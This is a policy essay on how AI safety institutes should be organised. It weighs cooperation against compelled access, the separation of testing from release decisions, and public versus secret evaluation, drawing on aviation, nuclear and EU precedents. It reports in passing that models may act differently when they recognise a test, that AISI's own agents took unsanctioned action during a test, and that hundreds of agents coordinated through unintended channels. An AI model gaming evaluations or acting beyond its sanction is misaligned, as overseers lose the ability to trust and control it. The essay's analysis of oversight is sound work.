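Joint research may raise the same difficulty later. In December 2025, AISI agreed to share data and ideas with Google DeepMind and to publish papers with it (AI Security Institute, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). One subject of the joint research is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes the work will help make AI systems safer. If the company comes to rely on such monitoring as a safeguard, AISI will have to assess a method it helped to invent.

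### Why cooperation may be worth the risk

Supporters of cooperation can point to how much the developers volunteered in 2025. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal guidance on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor for danger. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. Anthropic supplied documentation of known weaknesses and let testers see the classifiers' scores as they attacked. A legislator would have trouble listing all this in advance, and the list would soon be out of date. A hostile company could comply with a law requiring access by handing over only the model.

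Cooperation is also quick. Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes at critical stages, and it argues that sustained work finds more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation can. An engineer is more likely to tell a tester where a safeguard seems weak if the tester isn't gathering evidence for a penalty. If the developer then fixes the weakness before release, the public is safer from the start. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that continuing tests are essential to public confidence in advanced AI.

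This is a strong argument for cooperating to find flaws, though most of the evidence comes from companies describing their successes, and they are unlikely to write blog posts about collaborations that went badly. Even OpenAI's one-day repair was to a product already on sale, because CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released system.

The argument is much weaker when a developer can't repair the problem. A company that learns of a flaw in its classifier can fix it, keep its launch date and claim credit for the improvement, so c is small. If the problem is that the model contains too much information about making pathogens, the company may have to delay the release for months or cancel it. The company then has a strong reason to stop cooperating.

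Compulsory access might make engineers more guarded, but it doesn't have to end cooperation, because the law can set a minimum and developers can offer more. The US aviation regulator has had legal power over manufacturers and worked closely with them for decades, which is some evidence that compulsion and cooperation can coexist.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before anyone may fly it, but it lets manufacturers do part of the work themselves. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives act for the FAA in checking that designs meet its rules. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 after a five-year process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

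After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) largely defended delegation and found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules. The FAA had at first delegated only 35 of the project's 93 certification plans, and it kept approval of the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it near the end of the project. The committee warned that dismantling delegation could destroy the collaboration and expertise behind the safety record. In the United States, deaths per 100 million airline passengers had fallen from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

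That record is impressive, but Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines operated the two flights that crashed, so a US figure is a poor measure of what went wrong. The committee described its review as "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not try to assign fault. Even so, it wanted the FAA to address "potential undue pressure" on people doing delegated work, according to Aviation Today's *737 MAX Special Committee Report Seeks FAA Workforce Design Review Improvements* (2020).

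Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a much harsher verdict after an 18-month investigation. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

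In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 another representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might have required more certification work and pilot training. Not all of this broke the FAA's rules, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result.

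The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General partly agreed with both sides in 2021. It confirmed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

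Together the three inquiries make it hard to blame delegation alone. The FAA had legal power over the aircraft and retained oversight of MCAS for years, but it lacked crucial information. Boeing's representatives had some of it, but they worked for Boeing. The close relationship between the FAA and Boeing did not produce the candour it was supposed to when candour would have been expensive.

The access model applies here to single facts as well as whole products. Boeing could not refuse the FAA access to the aircraft because it needed the certificate, but it faced no penalty for keeping quiet about one bad simulator test. Fines for other failures were small relative to its profits. Under a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million, while its gross profits for 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. An AI law that required developers to hand over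 models, but not the results of their own dangerous-capability tests, could leave the same gap.

The FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing even though the agency had legal power over the company. The House committee described cases in which they overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Even if the law guaranteed an AI institute access, the institute would need some way to protect its testers' findings from its own management.

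AISI's testers are more independent than Boeing's representatives because the government employs them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and these auditors may be more like Boeing's representatives. But unlike the FAA, AISI can't keep a product off the market. Flaws in an AI model may also be harder to trace than the causes of a plane crash, so if a developer kept a bad test result from AISI, there might be no evidence to lead investigators to it.

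## Testing a model and deciding on its release

Unlike the FAA, which both examines an aircraft and decides whether it may fly, AISI examines AI models but leaves the decision on release to the companies that built them. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs listed ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous release. If Parliament creates that power, it will have to decide whether to give it to AISI, which does the testing, or to someone else.

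### What a finding can do

AISI's findings are advisory, so nobody has to act on them. Narayan (2026) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute's role is to build evidence to inform government decisions and help make AI more secure.

A finding can also trigger a decision by somebody else. Suppose a law gave ministers 14 days to allow or forbid a release whenever AISI reported that a model had passed a danger threshold. AISI would then control when ministers had to decide. If the law instead banned every model above the threshold, AISI would in effect decide which models could be released.

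An institute with a power to block can refuse permission itself, as the FAA can. (In the United States, Executive Order 14409 rules out licensing for AI models.)

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test every frontier model without giving it any say over release. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has similarly limited powers. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot ground an aircraft or change a safety rule.

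### Candour and the pilots' reports

The main argument for separating the tester from the gatekeeper is that developers will volunteer more to an institute that can't block a release. If the institute can block it, an engineer's remark about a weak safeguard could cost the company months of revenue, so its lawyers will want to read the engineer's messages before they are sent. Legal powers to demand documents don't solve this problem, because they can hardly force an engineer to mention a hunch.

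American aviation has faced this problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses and promised to waive most penalties for people who reported their own mistakes. But pilots still had to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In its advisory circular AC 00-46, the FAA concluded that the programme would work much better if NASA, which has no power over pilots, received and analysed the reports. NASA took over in April 1976.

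A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that identifies the sender. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then return the strip and remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a database that anyone can search. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations forbids the FAA to use the reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over 1.5 million reports.

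This is good evidence that people say more to someone who can't punish them. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the main change in 1976 was who received the reports. But the waiver stayed in place, so the case doesn't show that a separate recipient would have been enough without it.

NASA's method would be hard to apply to AI companies. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so removing names from a report protects its sender, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on that summer's incidents, describes a case in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated through unintended channels for several days. Anyone in the industry could guess which company had sent a report like that. The method might suit individual employees better, since an engineer could report a near miss without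 first persuading their employer to report it.

Separating the tester from the body that decides on release also achieves little if the tester passes on everything it hears. If an AISI finding triggered a ban by another body, developers would have the same reason to keep quiet as if AISI imposed the ban itself. The pilots' programme works because the law keeps the reports away from enforcers.

An equivalent rule for AI would have to settle what happens when a disclosure leads to a test. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model seems unusually good at virology, and AISI then tests it and confirms a serious danger. If the gatekeeper may use the test result, the engineer's remark has blocked the company's launch. If the gatekeeper may not use it, the government must ignore a danger it knows about. No government would do that when the danger is a biological weapon, so a promise to protect disclosures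 is credible only for lesser flaws. The aviation programme makes a similar compromise by excluding accidents.

### Tests as targets, and approvals to defend

If a product must pass a test before it can be sold, its maker has a reason to design it for the test. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the boot. They had no power over Volkswagen, and the company had not prepared for their test.

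An AI developer could do something similar without meaning to cheat, by training its model on tasks that resemble the official test until the score falls below the danger threshold. AISI already studies whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers would have less reason to discourage that behaviour if a model's release depended on its test results.

Giving the release decision to a separate regulator would not remove the pressure to train models for the test, because that pressure comes from the consequences of the score. Companies would face just as much of it if AISI ran the test and ministers banned every model that failed. But a tester that only advises has more freedom to respond, since it can change its tests every week and keep them secret without giving anyone grounds for complaint. A company whose launch is blocked will want to see the test and know that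 its competitors faced the same one, and meeting those demands makes the test easier to train for.

A gatekeeper may also be reluctant to reverse its earlier decisions. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did. The FAA may simply have misjudged how much time it had, but grounding the aircraft also meant admitting that certifying it had been a mistake.

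Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid this kind of problem. The board had been part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress moved it out in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an accident investigator has to be free to criticise the agencies that regulate transport.

AISI has already had to investigate itself. Narayan told Parliament that after AISI's own agents took unsanctioned action during a test, it stopped all relevant activity and published the results. AISI deserves credit for this, but it did not have to withdraw an approval to admit the mistake. If AISI licensed models and one of them later caused a disaster, somebody else would need to investigate.

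### Advice that nobody has to follow

The NTSB's record also shows the main weakness of separation, which is that the board can recommend changes but can't require them. It has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations and counts over 80% of them as adopted. The law helps a little when the board addresses a recommendation to the secretary of transportation. The secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the reply is public.

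The record is much worse for expensive recommendations. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began to call for technology that would stop a train automatically when its crew missed a signal. The railways objected to the cost. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020. By the board's count, about 300 people had died since 1969 in accidents that the technology could have prevented.

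A simple model shows how to weigh candour against power. Let d be the share of dangerous models that an advisory institute detects with the willing help of developers, and a the share of its warnings that somebody acts on. Let e be the share that an institute with a power to block detects when developers are more guarded, and g the share of its findings on which it uses the power. The advisory institute stops a × d of the dangerous models and the gatekeeper stops g × e. Separation is therefore safer when

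a × d > g × e

Suppose that candour raises detection of dangerous models from 50% for a gatekeeper to 80% for an adviser. If the gatekeeper acts on 90% of what it finds, it stops 45% of dangerous models. If developers or ministers act on 80% of the adviser's warnings, roughly the NTSB's average, the adviser stops 64%, and separation is much better. If they act on only 30%, the adviser stops 24%, and the gatekeeper is better even though it detects fewer dangerous models. With these invented figures, developers or ministers would need to act on about 56% of the adviser's warnings for it to match the gatekeeper.

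The right value of a depends on the cost of the remedy. Developers have repaired safeguards quickly, but a recommendation to cancel a model worth billions would look more like the NTSB's recommendation on trains. Candour is therefore worth more when a company can repair a flaw cheaply, and power is worth more when the danger can't be fixed that way. The NTSB could also repeat its advice for decades while the trains kept running, whereas an institute that tests a model shortly before its launch may get only one chance to give its advice, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

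### Who would understand the tests?

Supporters of a combined body can also point out that a separate regulator might not understand the results it receives, much as the FAA did not understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS. The problem could be worse for AI because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can evaluate models for national security risks, since this requires very sensitive knowledge. A new regulator would have to recruit its own experts with security clearances, from the same small pool as AISI, or rely on AISI's interpretation of the results.

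The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the usual example of a body that held too many roles. From 1954 it developed nuclear technology, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its licensing staff depended on safety research run by the part of the agency that developed reactors. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

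Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency. This separated regulation from promotion, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to separate testing from regulation. The same act gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research and told other federal agencies to cooperate with the NRC's requests for research. Congress evidently thought that a regulator needed testers who answered to it.

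After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC despite the split.

The AEC's history therefore supports putting the people who test a technology together with those who approve it, provided that neither group works for the people promoting it. Both existing AI institutes would have trouble meeting that condition. AISI shares a department with the officials who spread the use of AI in government, and the US centre's first listed task is to be industry's point of contact.

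A regulator could also keep a small team of experts to check the institute's work and commission further tests. This would cost less than a second institute and help the regulator catch some of the problems the institute misses.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from a long inquiry into AI. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but finds that companies that cooperate only by choice can still withhold a model until they release it, keep quiet about incidents, or refuse to act when the government thinks a model is unsafe and they don't. A right of access would deal only with the first of these. Disclosure depends partly on candour, and somebody needs the authority to settle disagreements.

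The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each. The division of work in the right-hand column of this table is inferred from the nature of each gap and is not the committee's own.

| Gap identified by the committee | Who would mainly have to fill it |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Ministers and Parliament |
| No statutory powers for access to models | Parliament, for the tester |
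| No independent verification of safety claims | Tester |
| Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Regulator |
| No safety evidence required before release | Regulator, with the tester's advice |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Parliament, which would have to choose who receives the reports |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Regulator or ministers |
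| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Regulator |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Parliament and the courts |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Parliament and the courts |

Only two of the ten items on the list are mainly about testing, so most of the list would remain even if AISI got everything it needs to do its present job well.

The committee separates testing a model from deciding on its release. It notes that AISI "is not a regulator" and wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. Accountability has been a problem. In September the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. MPs would expect quicker answers from AISI if it could stop a product launch.

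The candour argument also applies to the committee's proposal for mandatory incident reporting. If the body that can halt a model also receives the incident reports, companies have a reason to define "incident" narrowly. In American aviation, operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, while NASA collects reports of near misses in confidence. Britain could also use two channels for AI, with compulsory reports when an agent breaks into somebody else's system and confidential reports when it tries and fails.

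A British power to stop a release would also have limited reach. The committee points out that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it could not stop a company in California from training it or using it internally. Even AISI's access to models depends partly on the US government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House's request to American developers interrupted this access for 17 days.

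*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, also proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a new regulator and a dedicated AI bill, but it mostly addresses how people use AI, such as to profile prisoners or make sexualised deepfakes. A regulator designed for those problems would need quite different staff from one that judges whether a model can help make a weapon.

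The government has promised legislation before. Rough's 2026 briefing for MPs, *AI safety*, notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In its reply to an earlier Commons committee, the government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. That committee had heard suggestions that some developers were refusing access before release, and it wanted the government to name them, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

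By July 2025 ministers sounded less committed. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the question. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

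The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, as a witness on the same panel as two senior civil servants at the committee's hearing on 13 October. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. By convention, the government has two months to reply to a committee's report, in this case until 18 January 2027.

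### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given evaluation and enforcement to one body. Under the AI Act of 2024, only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI treaty. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

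The office can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the interface that customers use or through deeper technical means, including through the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

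The act does not require approval before release, so the office is not a licensing authority. It can take a model off the European market, but normally only after the model is released there. Removal does little if thousands of people have already downloaded the model's weights.

The act also contains a trigger of the weaker kind. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The alert can lead to an evaluation, but the Commission decides how to respond. The scientists can therefore warn about a model without having to defend a later decision to ban it or leave it alone.

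The office contracts out some of its testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose models. Contractors may have less to lose than the office's own staff from contradicting an earlier decision, though they still have a reason to please their customer. The office also has a milder form of the AEC's problem, because its tasks include encouraging European companies to develop and use AI.

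The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began in August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether developers tell the office less than they tell AISI. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety agreed to send the office a report on each new systemic-risk model's dangers and safeguards, normally before release. They have a reason to disclose less, because the staff who read the report work for an enforcer that could later use it against them.

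## Secret assessment and public reporting

A testing institute has to decide how much to disclose, regardless of who has the power to stop a release. A government may want to keep findings from its enemies, but secret findings can't reassure the public. Since June 2026 the United States has moved sharply towards secrecy, while Britain's AISI still publishes some of its work.

### What an institute can keep secret

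A test produces several kinds of information, and an institute can publish some and withhold others. The disadvantages to the developer in this table arise when the government withholds the information from the company as well as from the public.

| Information | What disclosure gives an attacker | What secrecy costs the developer | What it costs other researchers | What it costs legislators and the public |
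|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A list of dangerous tasks worth trying | It can't point out faulty questions | They can't repeat the test | Little, if outside experts have checked the questions |
| Methods | Tips for drawing out a model's full ability | It can't reproduce the result | They can't find errors in the test | They can't tell a thorough test from a weak one |
| Thresholds | Little | It can't plan a launch | They can't judge whether the threshold matches a real danger | They can't tell whether officials treat companies equally |
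| Scores | Which model is best for a given crime | It doesn't know which abilities to restrict | They have no baseline for their own tests | They can't see how fast the danger is growing |
| Vulnerabilities found | A working attack, until someone repairs the flaw | It can't repair the flaw | They can't look for the same flaw elsewhere | Customers can't protect themselves |
| Verdict | Confirmation that a model is worth stealing or misusing | It can't contest the decision | They can't compare it with their own conclusions | They have no grounds for trust or alarm |
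| Fact of a test | Very little | Little, since it usually supplied the model | They don't know how many results are missing | They can't tell whether the institute is doing its job |

The reasons for secrecy are strongest for test questions and vulnerabilities. A set of questions about growing a pathogen also lists the problems an attacker would have to solve. Published questions also end up in training data, so a later model may have memorised the answers. A vulnerability is usually dangerous for a shorter time, because once the developer has fixed it, a description mostly helps defenders, including other companies whose safeguards have the same weakness.

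It is hard to keep a threshold secret from the companies it applies to. Suppose a developer has its own version of a secret test, scored from 0 to 100, and learns only whether each model it submits is above the government's threshold. Submitting a model that scores 50 reveals which half of the scale contains the threshold, and a model that scores in the middle of that half halves the range again. After n such models the range is 100/2ⁿ points wide, so five models would narrow it to about 3 points. Real developers can't choose their models' scores so precisely, and their tests would only roughly match the government's. But a company that submits many models would still learn more than a newcomer, so a secret threshold tends to favour the largest developers.

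An institute also can't easily keep only its bad verdicts secret. If it announces that some models are safe and says nothing about the dangerous ones, people will soon infer that silence means a bad verdict. To hide the bad verdicts, it must also withhold the good ones, and then it can't use them to reassure the public.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to CAISI's reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The government shares its assessments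 with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The same section called for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model was covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a copy of the order annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

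A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Many readers got the newspaper's account through Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials apparently thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

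News reports disagree about how much CAISI had published before the halt. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited it with a "public track record" of more than forty evaluations. But NIST had said in May that CAISI had completed that many, not that it had published them, and ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* repeated the figure correctly. CAISI's best-known public reports were about Chinese models, and the public had probably seen only a fraction of the forty.

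Some of the secrecy also predates the order. NIST's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public had no right to CAISI's results even before the halt, when CAISI was still free to publish them.

The centre still publishes some work on methods, so ABC News's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test tasks for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, by then called CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). NIST published the draft guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. Outsiders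 can therefore still comment on how CAISSI thinks testers should measure some dangers, but they no longer learn its own results.

Ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, citing a national security concern that it did not disclose. Its export-control directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a US nonprofit. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it shut both models down worldwide. The concern was later said to be a narrow jailbreak, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

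The episode also weakens the order's assurance about licensing. The order rules out creating a licence only under its own section, and the department relied on a different power. Anthropic's customers lost access to both models and could not judge whether the danger justified the loss.

### The unreleased framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

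*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people familiar with the White House's meetings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the government's 30 days, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

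Even developers had trouble with these rules. In September they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models the framework covered, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that officials hadn't briefed might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. A voluntary scheme won't work well if it loses many participants this way.

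Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 4 August with nine questions. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and accepted that part of it might need a classified annex. Warner's office published the full letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators asked what standards would justify restricting a model, which laws the government was relying on, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. They did not ask for test questions or details of any vulnerability.

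They also argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, since the price may have risen for other reasons, but a business that suddenly loses access to a model has a reason to keep a foreign one as a backup.

Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026), they conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. But Congress was drafting its own AI rules without seeing the administration's, and the groups feared that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would entrench them.

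Protect Democracy had already requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. In its court filing, it said those who needed the records soon included California legislators about to vote on AI standards and independent evaluators studying the same risks.

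The first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, with nearly everything of interest blacked out by officials. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the pages. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. In autumn, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

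### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

AISI makes a different choice about what to publish. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. AISI has also published its alarming findings on Mythos and the investigation of its own agents' misconduct.

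The institute withholds the details that an attacker could copy, such as those in its 2025 reports to OpenAI on weaknesses in the company's safeguards.

For most rows of the table this is a sensible compromise, and it seems to have done no obvious harm. Its weakness is that AISI chooses what to release. Without a list of every test, someone who reads reports on ten models can't tell whether AISI tested ten or forty, or whether it published the ten least awkward results. A public list that marked each result as published, delayed or withheld would fix much of this problem. AISI could leave unreleased models off the list until their launch to avoid revealing a developer's plans to competitors.

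### The case for secrecy

The White House has not explained its reasons in any detail. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A defender of the policy could still make a serious case for it.

The best tests of hacking ability may draw on what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. A foreign government that saw these tests would learn which methods the agency has mastered, and perhaps which defences still stop it. Scores can be sensitive too. If an institute announced that a model already on sale was unusually good at attacking power grids, criminals would find out at the same time as grid operators. Developers may also be more candid with a tester that publishes nothing, and secret tests are harder to train for.

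Secrecy creates its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could come to hold sensitive details of several companies' models, which would make those systems attractive to hackers.

James Sanders, one of the CNAS researchers, accepts that evaluators often keep their questions secret. But they routinely publish their results and methods, including for tests of hacking, which makes the order's classified process unusual. Officials also have to decide whether to raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only the most advanced models, or leave it fixed, so that it covers more models every year. Sanders points out that a classified process gives them more freedom to decide which models to cover and requires outsiders to trust them much more.

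Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported halt on grounds of competition in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser (Budd, 2026). The letter, published in full in his office's release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), argues that published findings help other American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe foreign models. Budd supports a role for the NSA and asks only that the government let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". This request is modest, because the officials who ordered the halt would still decide what was possible, but they would at least need a reason for withholding each report.

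These objections don't refute most of the case for secrecy. Almost nobody is asking the NSA to publish its test questions. Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the government should hide anything that could help with a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The dispute since August has mostly been about information of this kind, and the case for secrecy hardly applies to it. A hacker gains almost nothing from knowing how a company can appeal, for example. The list of trusted partners is the best candidate for an exception, because those organisations will have early access to powerful models and a thief could use the list to choose targets.

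### How the US government handles software flaws

The NSA and other American agencies face a similar choice when they discover a flaw in widely used software. They can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Several agencies make this choice together in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010.

The rules of the process were secret at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them in 2014 and received a redacted copy in 2015. In November 2017 the White House published a charter that names the participating agencies and lists what they must consider, such as how widely the product is used, how much damage the flaw could do and how likely somebody else is to find it. The government still keeps its decisions about particular flaws secret.

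This precedent counts heavily against withholding the AI framework. The government published its rules for handling some of its most sensitive secrets, and there is no public sign that this harmed American intelligence. The precedent gives much weaker support to the idea that published rules make officials accountable. The first official count, for 2023, included the 39 flaws the government had disclosed but not the number it had kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the government chooses secrecy.

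The process has also failed badly at least once. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals' WannaCry software used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. (The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.)

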